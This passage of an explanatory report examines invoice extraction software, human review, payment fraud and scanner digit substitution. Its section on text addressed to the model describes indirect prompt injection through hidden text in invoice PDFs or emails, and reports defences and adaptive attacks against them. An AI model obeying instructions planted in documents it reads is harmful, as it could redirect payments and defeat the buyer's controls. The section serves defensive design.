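If a person can check an invoice for 2.00 and catches every error, the check is worth paying for on the large invoice but not on the Lindner one. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2.00 / (0.1 × 119.60), or about 17%, for the Lindner invoice and 2.00 / (0.1 × 50,050), or 0.04%, for the large one.

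The software could pass the small invoice at 83% confidence but would need 99.96% for the large one. A single threshold of 99% would send many small invoices to reviewers unnecessarily, while allowing an error rate on large ones 25 times the break-even rate. Few confidence scores are reliable enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99.96%, so a person should check every very large invoice.

The result depends on the recovery rate, which varies. If the buyer recovered only 9% of a duplicate Lindner payment, as Richmond did with its newly found duplicates, the expected cost would rise from 0.12 to 0.68 and the break-even error rate would fall to about 3%. Large overpayments may be easier to recover because someone notices them sooner, but the buyer may still not get the money back if the supplier goes bankrupt. The expected cost is also an average, so it understates the danger of a single loss that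 the company could not afford.

The formula covers only errors that other checks miss. Staff also have to resolve the errors those checks catch, so a poor extraction system can be expensive even if it causes no wrong payments.

### Other costs

A misread date can cost more than the expected loss from a duplicate. If Lindner offers 2% off for payment within ten days and the software misses the offer, the buyer loses 13.92. The Ottawa Auditor General's *Follow-up to the 2015 Audit of Accounts Payable* mentions such discounts and suggests better-configured scanning could capture invoice details more accurately. In Ottawa, a clerk also compares the software's reading with the original invoice.

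If the software instead records a due date that is too late, the buyer may owe a late fee. At 8% a year, paying Lindner 30 days late would cost 4.58 in interest. The supplier also has to manage without the money, which is why Somerset's staff started writing cheques.

Tax errors can remain after a wrong payment is refunded. If the software reads Lindner's VAT as 176.00 instead of 116.00, a buyer that reclaims VAT would claim 60.00 too much. If the buyer recorded a duplicate invoice, it would claim the 116.00 twice, and a refund from Lindner would not by itself correct the tax return.

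Wrong quantities can distort stock records. If the software records 50 trays when the warehouse received 5, and the company uses that figure to update its stock records, the system will show 45 trays that don't exist and may not reorder when the real ones run out.

Duplicates also misstate the accounts. A second Lindner invoice adds 580.00 to the buyer's recorded purchases until someone corrects it. Unreliable records can also make the audit more expensive. The BBC's *Taunton Deane council defends Southwest One over charge* reports that auditors charged both Taunton Deane and Somerset County Council extra, and that the new accounting system was blamed.

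### Estimates from recovery firms

Companies that recover overpayments publish much larger estimates than these cases support, and they earn more if customers believe they have overpaid. Liberata, whose fee depends on the money it recovers, says in *Duplicate Payments Recovery* that up to 0.5% of invoices are paid more than once. Another Liberata page doubles that figure in its title, *Approximately 1% of all invoices paid are paid more than once*.

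Liberata calculates that an organisation spending £50 million a year could lose £750,000 over three years at a duplicate payment rate of 0.5%. This assumes that duplicates are as large as the average invoice and that the organisation recovers none of the money. In Richmond, the average invoice was about $22,800, even counting the tax rebates, while the duplicates the city had missed averaged $5,600. All 50 duplicates came to about 0.1% of the city's spending, and those still unrecovered came to less than 0.003%.

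Apexanalytix, which recovers overpayments, analysed more than 400 million invoices. Duplicates accounted for 18% of the losses it found, payments on cancelled invoices, contracts or services for 14%, and pricing discrepancies for 13% (Bacudo, 2026, *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP*). These shares of losses don't show how often payments go wrong or separate misread invoices from other causes.

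Public records also rarely separate errors made by software from those made by staff or suppliers. The City of Richmond (2020) reports that it introduced OCR in fiscal 2019 to read the supplier, invoice number, purchase order number and amount. Ali lists variations in invoice numbers among the common causes of duplicates, but does not say whether software, staff or suppliers introduced them. The auditor left the causes to a wider audit of accounts payable, for which the Richmond Office of the City Auditor's *FY 2027 Audit Plan* (2026) allows 1,500 hours. If the ledger contains both 2026-0417 and 2026-O417, the auditors will need the original documents and the software's first reading of each to tell whether the letter O came from the software, an employee or the supplier.

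## Whether people catch the errors: an experiment on data entry

Uber and many other companies have a person compare the extracted record with the PDF before they pay. How much this protects them depends on how many errors the person notices. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which students copied paper forms into a computer.

### Checking by eye and typing twice

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. One group typed each sheet once. Another typed each sheet once and then compared the entries with the paper by eye. The third typed each sheet twice, and the computer flagged differences between the two versions.

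The students who checked by eye ended up with about 31 times as many errors as those who typed the data twice. They did not do significantly better than the students who hadn't checked at all, though the experiment may have missed a small benefit. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing.

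An invoice reviewer usually checks entries made by someone else or by software. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, tested a task closer to this. They filled in a spreadsheet from 20 paper sheets, added errors, and asked 38 students to find and correct them. Of the 680 values, an average of 12.42 were still wrong after students checked by eye, compared with 0.47 after they retyped the data. When the experimenter read the paper aloud while the student watched the screen, an average of 1.14 were still wrong, but only seven students used this method. Johnson and colleagues don't report how many errors they added, so the share that students caught is unknown.

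In a larger experiment, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) gave 412 students 20 sheets with planted errors. Retyping the data was again the most accurate method, but it was slower than the others. Reading the values aloud alone was often more accurate than reading with a partner, but it was more accurate than checking by eye for only one type of data.

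Retyping probably works better because the computer makes the comparison. Someone checking by eye has to read 480.00 on the page, read 430.00 on the form and notice the difference, while someone retyping only has to read the page and type the amount. With a review screen that shows the PDF beside a completed form, like Uber's, people check by eye, which is the weaker method.

### Reviewing software that is usually right

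The students in the planted-error experiments knew that their job was to find mistakes, but an accounts payable clerk who has just seen fifty correct invoices may start approving them at a glance. This tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it, because it is usually right, is called over-reliance or automation bias. Rare errors are also harder to find. In laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays, people miss a larger share of the targets when they are rare. If 4% of invoices have one wrong value each and an invoice has 20 values, a clerk who reads everything will see one wrong value in every 500.

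High confidence scores can add to the problem. Jin and colleagues describe four cases in which a model returned a wrong value with a stated confidence of at least 90%. A reviewer who sees "90%" beside a value has a reason to stop checking. It may be better to use the scores to choose which invoices people review, without showing reviewers the scores.

On the other hand, clerks know their suppliers and would probably question a bill from Lindner for 69,600 euros, whereas the students were copying data that meant little to them. In the small Tesisquare test described earlier, reviewers corrected about four-fifths of the documents that current software had got wrong.

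### Choosing invoices for review

Checking every invoice is expensive, so companies use confidence scores to decide which ones a person checks. The scores are calibrated if extracted values scored 95% are right 95% of the time. To test this, a company can take 1,000 values with scores of about 95% and compare them with the documents. If 880 are right, there are 120 errors, compared with about 50 expected from calibrated scores.

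A system's scores need to be higher for right values than for wrong ones, as well as being well calibrated. If 73% of all values are right, a system that scores every value at 73% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the errors.

Kumar measured both properties for GPT-4o's invoice readings. In this table, the sorting score runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The calibration gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the confidence scores and the share of values that were right.

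| Source of the confidence score | Sorting | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its own text | 0.705 | 24.5 |
| Confidence the model stated when asked | 0.692 | 16.3 |
| Agreement among five readings | 0.744 | 7.5 |
| Combined system | 0.928 | 19.9 |
| Combined system, recalibrated | 0.926 | 3.4 |

The combined system uses 40 signals, including the model's probabilities, the sharpness of the image and the agreement between the model's answers to two differently worded requests. The OCR program's confidence score was especially useful because it usually falls when the print is unclear, whereas a language model can misread a smudged digit and still give its answer a high probability.

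Before recalibration, the combined system ranked values well, but its percentages were wrong by about 20 points on average. Kumar corrected them using a set of values with known answers, adjusting each score to match the share of values at that level that were right. This made the percentages usable and hardly changed the order of the values.

A confidence threshold can be worthless if the scores are unreliable. If the software had accepted every value with a stated confidence above 50%, it would have accepted all 267 test values, including about 71 wrong ones.

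According to Kumar, the 99.1% accuracy mentioned earlier applies to 80% of the values, but that is impossible on this test. Sending the 53 lowest-scoring values to a person would leave at least 18 of the 71 errors among the 214 accepted values, so their accuracy could be no higher than about 92%. The 99.1% may apply to a smaller group of values.

Jin and colleagues set the threshold by running the system on documents with known answers. For each type of field, they choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted values below a limit, with a margin for chance. The method gives a statistical guarantee if future documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

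The system could accept so few fields on real invoices partly because the model read them poorly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got only 54% of the fields right, so even with a perfect confidence score, the system could have accepted at most 57% of them while keeping errors among the accepted fields to 5%. A stronger model would leave fewer fields for people to review.

A 5% limit is also too lenient for the values that control a payment, such as the total, the IBAN and the invoice number. A company can set stricter limits for these fields than for product descriptions, but it needs more data to show that it meets them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of accepted totals are wrong, it would have to check about 600 and find no errors.

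### An example with 10,000 invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and its software makes an error on 400 of them. The threshold flags 2,000 invoices for review, including 300 of the 400 with errors. Reviewers notice 80% of those errors, or 240, and miss 60. The other 100 invoices with errors are never reviewed, so 160 errors remain.

```
errors left = invoices with errors × (1 − share flagged × share noticed)
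            = 400 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.80)
            = 160
```

The company could improve any part of this process:

| Change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| No change | 160 |
| Reviewers miss 10% of the errors they see, not 20% | 130 |
| The threshold misses 50 invoices with errors, not 100 | 120 |
| Reviewers notice every error they see | 100 |
| People review all 10,000 invoices | 80 |
| The software makes errors on 200 invoices, not 400 | 80 |

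Halving the software's errors helps more than halving the misses at either later stage. It gives the same result as reviewing every invoice, without the extra 8,000 reviews. Tesisquare reported that reviewing a flagged document takes 45 seconds. At that rate, the extra reviews would take 100 hours and remove 80 errors, or 75 minutes per error. If only flagged invoices are reviewed, even perfect reviewers would leave 100 errors, because those errors are on invoices they never see.

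These results hold only if the other rates stay the same. With fewer errors to find, reviewers might become less attentive. If they noticed only 60% of them after the software improved, 110 errors would remain, still fewer than 160.

The order of the other improvements also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they notice only 40% of errors, which is plausible given how badly the students did when they checked by eye, 280 errors remain. Halving the number that reviewers miss would reduce this to 190, but halving the number that the threshold misses would reduce it only to 260. A company with weak reviewers should therefore improve the review before sending them more invoices.

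In practice, the company sees the 240 corrections but not the 160 remaining errors. To estimate how many errors pass the threshold, it can check a random sample of the 8,000 invoices that nobody reviewed. A sample of 400 would contain about five with errors. If the company found five, it could conclude only that the 8,000 invoices probably include between 30 and 230 with errors. If it checked 400 every month and found 60 with errors in a year, the range would narrow to about 75 to 130 a month.

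The people who check the sample should retype the important values. If they check by eye and notice only 80% of errors, the company will underestimate the number that got through.

### Designing the review

The student experiments suggest a change to the review screen. For the most important amounts, the company can hide the extracted value, show the page and ask the reviewer to type the number. The software then compares the typed number with the extracted one. For the Lindner invoice, the reviewer might retype the total and the two quantities but not the product descriptions, because retyping all 20 values would use up much of the time that automation saves.

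Errors can also remain after people resolve differences between the two sets of entries. In the 2019 experiment, whenever students who typed the data again made errors, they had made the two sets match, sometimes by adding a new mistake. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. That person should look at the page before seeing the two entries, because it is easy to guess quickly when a screen offers a choice between 480.00 and 430.00.

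Highlighting the source of each value speeds up review because the reviewer doesn't have to search the page for it, but they still have to compare the values by eye. Reviewers can spot a swapped column this way only if the highlighted area includes the column heading. If the screen shows only a cropped "12.00", a reviewer can confirm that the digits match without noticing that 12 is the quantity, not the price. Highlighting only the doubtful values directs attention to where errors are most likely, but reviewers may then ignore the rest of the invoice.

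A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as the researchers did. If it adds 50 invoices with known errors to the queue and reviewers catch 40, the estimate is 80%, with a likely range of 66% to 90%. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, because a total with an extra zero is easier to notice than a due date from the wrong line. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because errors become less rare. The test invoices must be copies that the system cannot post or pay.

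Large invoices may justify a second approver. If two people each notice 80% of errors independently, together they notice 96%. In the example, they would miss 12 of the 300 errors shown to them, instead of 60. But their checks are unlikely to be independent if they look at the same screen. The second may assume that the first has checked the figures, and the first may check less carefully because someone else will look. If the second approver sees only the document and types the amount and bank account number, the result depends less on the first person's work.

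A company could combine these methods by using highlighting for small invoices and retyping for any invoice above a value limit. It should check an independent figure against the limit, such as the purchase order total, if available. Otherwise, an invoice for 69,600.00 that the software misread as 696.00 could fall below the limit and avoid retyping.

### The case for less review

Human checking takes time, and people also make errors, at rates that vary widely. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* compares four research sites where staff entered study data twice. The share of values with a typing error ranged from 0.015% to 2.12% across the sites. At the worst site, 44% of participants' records had at least one error.

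People make more mistakes with harder material. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% when one person extracts data from research articles, regardless of experience. The estimate counts even small discrepancies as errors, and research articles are harder to interpret than invoices, so it is a poor guide to error rates in accounts payable. But it does show that manual extraction doesn't guarantee accuracy.

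On documents with a regular structure, even simple software can be more accurate than people. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* describes a program that read numbers from 100 lung-function reports without an error. People who entered the same information by hand made six errors in 1,100 values, despite using double entry. The reports contained structured text, which is much easier for software to read than a scanned invoice in an unfamiliar layout.

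Reviewers can also introduce errors into values that the software extracted correctly. Suppose they do this to 1% of the correct invoices they review. In the earlier example, they review 1,700 correct invoices and add 17 errors, which raises the number of remaining errors from 160 to 177. If they review all 10,000 invoices, they add 96 errors to the 9,600 correct ones and miss 80 existing errors, which leaves 176. The company would do five times as many reviews and have only one fewer error.

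The 1% is an assumption, and a careful reviewer might do much less damage. A company can measure its own rate by keeping both the extracted value and the reviewer's change, then checking a sample of changes against the documents. If reviewers of small, routine invoices do about as much harm as good, the company should stop reviewing those invoices and rely on automatic checks and random samples.

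### Bookkeeping without a reviewer

Leaving out the reviewer is riskier when the software also decides what to do with the values it reads. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested AI agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks in July. The test comes from Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI, and Ramp, which makes finance software. Each task is set at an invented company at the end of a month. The agent must find an average of 7.5 relevant files and use tools such as spreadsheets and accounting software, with no person to answer questions. Experts wrote about 14 criteria per task on average, and a language model graded the answers.

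Claude Fable 5 had the best mean score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, but none got more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) entirely right in all eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a more lenient measure, getting 21.5% of tasks entirely right at least once. Without a reviewer or some other check, a company could not tell which attempts had succeeded.

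The errors in these tasks have different causes from extraction errors. Benchek and colleagues analysed 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that most failures were in reasoning. The agents usually found the right documents but then applied the wrong rule or dropped a correct intermediate result. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. Reading every number in the report correctly would not have prevented that mistake.

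Data entry, the category closest to accounts payable, covers 26 tasks such as posting supplier bills and updating transactions. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.6% on these, barely above its overall result. A failed criterion can reflect a wrong ledger account or a missed instruction in another file, so the score doesn't mean that the model would misread 41% of the values on an invoice. The researchers also selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so the results underestimate how well agents handle routine bookkeeping.

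Scores have risen since July. In November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. These differences are well within the margin of error. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, which now has 100 tasks and averages four attempts instead of three. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that the best models "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try".

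Human accountants also find such tasks difficult. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. Working without AI, they scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. It cost $0.21 per criterion met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant.

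This is strong evidence that AI can do some well-defined accounting work better and more cheaply than people. But the accountants worked under hard conditions. They had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the companies. The tasks also contained traps in which overlooking one number could ruin the score, and the task writers had expected junior accountants to score only 30%. Barton, who works at Mercor, had originally planned to measure how much AI helped accountants, but the model's perfect scores left them nothing to improve, so the study doesn't show how many of an AI system's errors an accountant would notice.

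## A false invoice read correctly: the fraud against Google and Facebook

Comparing an extracted record with its PDF can reveal extraction errors, but it can't reveal that the PDF itself is false. Between 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook sent more than $120 million to bank accounts controlled by Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, believing they were paying Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware manufacturer.

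### A company with the supplier's name

Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, a 2019 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. The Latvian broadcaster LSM gives the registered name as Quanta Computer Inc. SIA and the address as an apartment building in Daugavpils.

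Emails that appeared to come from Quanta's employees then told staff at the two companies to pay into these accounts the money they owed Quanta for real goods and services. The Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019) reports losses of about $23 million for Google in 2013 and $98 million for Facebook in 2015.

Prosecutors also describe forged invoices, contracts and letters, with false executive signatures and corporate stamps from the victim companies, that were sent to banks to justify the large transfers. Roberts (2017), in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, reports that false invoices also went to Facebook, which paid them. The prosecutors' press releases mention only emails to the two companies, so it is unclear how much of the money was paid in response to invoices and how much in response to emails alone.

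Rimasauskas pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times, a prosecutor told the judge at the hearing that he had "created the infrastructure" for the payments, but that the government did not allege he had induced them himself. His accomplices remained unidentified. The judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

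The victims recovered most of their money. In *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million* (2017), prosecutors credited the companies and their banks with acting quickly. Google told Roberts it had recouped the funds, and Facebook said it had recovered the bulk of them. If the restitution order equals what was still missing, they had recovered about 78% by the time of the sentence. Fortune (2017) reported that Quanta said it had suffered no financial harm, so the two companies presumably also paid what they actually owed it.

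### What perfect extraction would have done

Suppose a thief sends Lindner's customer a copy of invoice 2026-0417 with only the IBAN changed. The software reads all 20 values correctly. The sums agree, and the IBAN passes the check-digit test because the account exists. The customer ordered and received the lamps and trays, so the three-way match passes too. A second model returns the same record, and a reviewer who retypes the IBAN from the page types the thief's account number.

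If the customer pays the false invoice, its duplicate check will later block Lindner's genuine one, which has the same number. The customer may not learn of the fraud until Lindner asks to be paid.

Uber's plan to stop reviewing invoices from suppliers with a perfect record carries the same risk. That record measures how well the software has read a supplier's invoices, and a false invoice from a thief imitating the supplier would also skip review.

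### Checking who is asking for the money

The simplest protection is to pay only the account in the supplier master file and check the invoice's IBAN against it. A mismatch then stops the payment, whether a thief changed the IBAN or the software misread it. Software suits this job well because it can compare every character on every invoice.

Thieves therefore try to get the master file changed. In *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al* (2021), US prosecutors allege that a healthcare company received emails announcing new payment details for one of its vendors, then sent more than $1 million to a conspirator's account. Once a buyer accepts such a change, the comparison passes the false invoices and flags the supplier's genuine ones. Google described its case to Roberts as a fraud "against our vendor management team", which suggests that supplier records may have been the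 target there too.

Before changing a supplier's account details, the buyer should confirm the request by calling a number it had before the request arrived, because a number in the email or on the invoice may lead to the thief. Replying to the email is no safer if the thief controls the supplier's mailbox. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes compromised phone numbers and online meetings in its definition of business email compromise, the usual name for this kind of fraud. It also warns that criminals can clone voices to request payments, which makes a call the buyer receives weaker evidence than one it makes.

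Companies should also have different people edit supplier records and approve payments. This makes it harder for an employee acting alone to redirect money. It protects less against an outsider, because both people may rely on the same forged letter. The approver should at least check that someone made the call.

A purchase order and a goods receipt are harder to forge than an invoice because they are the buyer's own records. Requiring both before payment keeps a company from paying for goods nobody ordered, but it would not have helped Google or Facebook in cases where the debt was real.

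The table shows how these checks would deal with three false claims on Lindner's customer:

| Check | Copied invoice with a new IBAN | Forged letter changing the IBAN on file, then an invoice | Invoice from an unknown supplier for goods never ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct extraction, sums and check digits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order and receipt | Pass | Pass | Stop |
| IBAN compared with supplier master file | Stop | Pass, if someone accepted the letter | Stop |
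| Call to a contact already on file | Stop | Stop | No contact to call |
| Separate people for records and payments | Pass | Pass, if both trust the letter | Pass, if both trust the invoice |

Only the call to the supplier stops the forged letter. Comparing the letter with the invoice and the contract adds little if all three came from the thief, because well-prepared forgeries match each other.

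A matching account name is also weak evidence that an invoice is genuine. Rimasauskas's company had almost exactly the supplier's name, so a bank that compared the names might have accepted the payment. The location of the accounts was a better warning, since the supplier was Taiwanese and the accounts were in Latvia and Cyprus. A rule that holds the first payment after any change of bank country would be easy to automate, though it would also delay payments to genuine suppliers that open accounts abroad.

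### How much money this kind of fraud takes

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were 10% higher than in 2024. According to CyberScoop, wire transfers made up most of the total. The category is wider than false invoices, since it includes house buyers who sent their deposits to an impostor, and the FBI doesn't say how many cases involved an invoice.

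It has no figure for AI-generated invoices either. The closest is a count of 135 business email compromise complaints that mention AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. The count could be too high or too low, because a victim can't usually tell whether a model wrote the email or drew up the invoice, and a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the thief used it.

All these figures are reported losses. Estimates that try to include unreported fraud are far higher, but they cover scams of every kind. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares its $150 billion figure with the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI, while Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These estimates differ by a factor of more than three, so they are a poor basis for any calculation about invoices. Companies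 may also report fraud at a different rate from individuals, so multiplying the $3.05 billion by the ratio of estimated to reported losses would be a guess.

Speed matters a great deal once the money has been sent. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 incidents of various kinds of fraud and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. One incident was a payment of over $6 million by a city government in Oregon. A month earlier, a house buyer in Missouri had sent money to the same account, and the FBI had asked the bank to freeze it. So when the city's money arrived, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the payment. The city was lucky that the thieves had used the account before. The account's owner was also a scam victim, so proving that an account belongs to a real person does little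 to show who will end up with the money.

### Text addressed to the model

Text in a document can also mislead the software that reads it. A language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice together, so it may follow instructions in the invoice as though they came from the company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A PDF can hold text that a program extracts but a person looking at the page doesn't see, so a reviewer may have no chance of noticing it. The email itself is another route, since systems like Uber's read the message as well as the attachment.

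The harm depends on what the company lets the model do. A model that only fills in the Lindner schema can at worst return twenty wrong values, which the buyer still compares with the order and the supplier master file before paying. If the model can also edit supplier records, approve invoices or release payments, a sentence in a document could lead directly to a transfer. Giving one model all these permissions also undoes the separation of duties, because a thief then has to deceive only one system.

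### Defences and their test results

One defence is for the software to mark the document's text and tell the model to extract values from it but never follow instructions in it. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of marking text, which they called spotlighting. The share of attacks that worked fell from over 50% to below 2%.

Even a 2% success rate is high for payments, because a thief who sent 50 such documents could expect one to work. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. Newer models may resist better, but a buyer should ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the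 defence.

A second defence is to give the model that reads invoices no authority over payments. It returns values, and ordinary code with fixed rules compares them with the company's records. That code doesn't interpret sentences, so instructions written on an invoice have no effect on it. A person, or a separate program that never sees the document, releases the payment.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a more flexible version, CaMeL, in 2025. One model plans the work from the user's request without seeing outside documents, and another reads the documents but can't take any action. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that includes paying bills. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. The drop in completed tasks should be smaller for a routine job like invoice processing,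 where a company knows the steps in advance and can write the plan itself.

This separation protects the sequence of actions, but it doesn't ensure that the values are correct. If an employee asks the system to pay Lindner's bill and the bill has a thief's IBAN on it, a system that takes the account number from the page will pay the thief while following the employee's instructions. The comparison with the supplier master file is still necessary.

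The third defence looks for hidden text. A program turns the page into an image, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the text embedded in the file. Words that appear only in the embedded text are suspicious, while those that appear only in the image, such as a name in a logo, are usually harmless. Scanned invoices will cause false alarms, because the text stored behind a scan often contains recognition errors. The comparison also misses visible instructions. Giving the model only the page image keeps invisible text away from it, but the model can still read visible instructions.

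An invoice that fails this comparison should go to someone who can see the embedded text and who will ask the supplier, through a known contact, whether it sent the file. It should not go into the ordinary review queue, where a clerk would compare the extracted values with a page that looks normal.

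## Scanners that changed numbers: Xerox and the records an auditor needs

A page can also contain false information when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2013 a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that prints, copies and scans. A printout of the scan listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14. The paper plan had the right areas. The computer scientist David Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traced the error to the scanner, which had replaced digits in the scanned image.

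### A 65 that became an 85

Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the machine wasn't converting the image to text. Three areas on the plan were wrong. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a 7556 made different ones in each of three runs.

In a scanned cost table, 65 became 85. Someone noticed the error several weeks later because such tables usually list their numbers in ascending order. After Kriesel published the scan, readers pointed out that a 60 in the same table had become an 80.

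He then printed a page of numbers in 7-point type and scanned it. Many sixes came out as eights, though the sixes around them were correct. The false eights had the dent on the left side of a real 8, so they weren't just badly scanned sixes.

The errors came from the way the machines saved space. They stored scans in JBIG2, an image format designed for pages of text. The software cuts the page into small pieces and groups similar ones. It stores one picture for each group and reuses it wherever a piece from that group appeared. A page with 200 sixes may need only one picture of a 6. But if the software puts a 6 in a group of eights, the file shows an 8 in its place.

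Many other compression methods blur the digits, so a reader can see that they may be unreliable. Here the wrong digit is a clear picture of a real character from the same page, usually in the same typeface. JBIG2 also has a variant that stores the differences between each piece and the shared picture, so the original can be restored exactly. Kriesel says Xerox seems to have left that step out, and he blames the company's software rather than the format.

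### Xerox's changing account

Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. Over the next week, none of the support staff he dealt with knew that scans could change digits, so he published his findings. Francis Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, then blamed a combination of compression and resolution settings and recommended the factory defaults. The machines' web interface already displayed the warning "character substitution errors may occur" beside the setting that produced the smallest files. Xerox called that setting "normal", although the default was the next one up, "higher".

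Rick Dastin, who ran Xerox's office products business, told customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* on 7 August that they would not see the problem at the factory settings. He defended the smallest-file setting as useful for slow networks and large stores of low-quality images, and wrote that he expected most customers to use a better setting for important numbers.

The compression saved little space by the standards of office storage. In *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, Kriesel reports file sizes of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes for one test at the three settings. For a million such files, the difference between the smallest and the largest is 46 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

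That test also disproved Xerox's assurance. Kriesel had already found altered digits at the default setting, and now he found them at the highest quality setting too. Both times he scanned at 300 dots per inch, above the recommended minimum of 200. On 11 August Dastin acknowledged that an eight-year-old software bug affected these settings as well, though they made substitution much less likely. Two days later, Xerox (2013) described substitution at the default settings as "unlikely" in a question-and-answer sheet.

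The patch removed pattern matching from every setting. In *Xerox patch pretested*, Kriesel reports that he could find altered numbers within seconds on every test page before installing it, and found none afterwards. According to Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013), the first patches came out on 22 August and the last on 10 October. Owners had to install the patches themselves, and Xerox had no complete list of its customers, so it is unclear how many machines still have the bug. According to reseller data Kriesel cites, hundreds of thousands of machines were affected.

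The bug affected scanning to email and internet fax, both of which can carry invoices to an accounts payable department. Printing, copying and traditional fax were unaffected. Kriesel lists incorrect invoices among the possible results but doesn't document a wrong payment. Companies that asked him for help wanted to avoid publicity, so the cost of the bug is unknown.

### What German guidance did next

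Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline on replacement scanning, in which an organisation scans a paper document and then destroys the paper. According to the PDF Association, an industry body, the BSI banned the grouping method, including the variant that stores the differences, for scans with legal significance from 16 March 2015.

In a later version, BSI (2017) extended the ban to all "symbol coding", its term for this family of methods. It explained that faulty software could swap characters, and even with correct software nobody could reliably confirm that the scan matched the paper. It still allowed other compression methods, including some that lose detail.

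A ban is easier to apply if it also covers the variant that can restore the page exactly, though this may seem too strict. An office that buys a scanner can't easily tell which variant it uses, or whether the software has a bug. Xerox's own support staff didn't know about the problem.

The rules bind federal agencies, and private companies can choose to follow them. An auditor should not rely on the checklist alone, because the BSI's 2020 test specification specifies "suitable" compression without mentioning symbol coding. The BSI replaced that version in December 2024.

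Kriesel goes further than the guideline and argues that the affected scans have no legal value, even if no digit changed, because nobody can prove what was on the paper. He calls his legal assessment amateurish, but in his *Conference call with Xerox*, Tse agrees that Xerox could not disprove a customer's claim that such a scan was wrong. However, a purchase order, a bank record or the supplier's copy could still confirm a disputed amount.

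The guideline forbids destroying the paper before a quality check. The Bundesarchiv's *Verfahren des Scannens in der elektronischen Aktenführung* (2024), advice from Germany's federal archive on scanning for electronic files, says that agencies usually keep the paper for a few days or weeks. For large volumes, they may check only samples. Someone who looks over the scans quickly will notice missing pages and faint print, but probably not a sharp 8 that should be a 6. If a bug goes undiscovered for eight years, most of the paper will be gone by then.

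A company can test its scanners with Kriesel's method by printing a page of known numbers in small type, scanning it and comparing every digit. It should repeat the test whenever it changes a scanner's software or settings.

### A review that finds nothing wrong

Suppose Lindner's invoice arrives on paper, and the buyer's scanner changes the total from 696.00 to 896.00. The extraction software correctly reads 896.00 from the image. As with a forged invoice, neither a reviewer nor a second model will find a difference between the record and the scanned page, and the source location leads to a clear number.

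The sum check fails, because 580.00 + 116.00 is 696.00. But when the reviewer looks at the scan, Lindner appears to have added up its invoice wrongly. Other values, such as the quantities on a delivery note without prices, cannot be checked against a sum.

To find such errors, the buyer has to compare the scan with a record the scanner didn't produce, such as the purchase order, the supplier's own file or the original paper. The buyer can avoid the problem by asking Lindner to email the PDF from its accounting software. Printing and scanning that PDF would bring the risk back.

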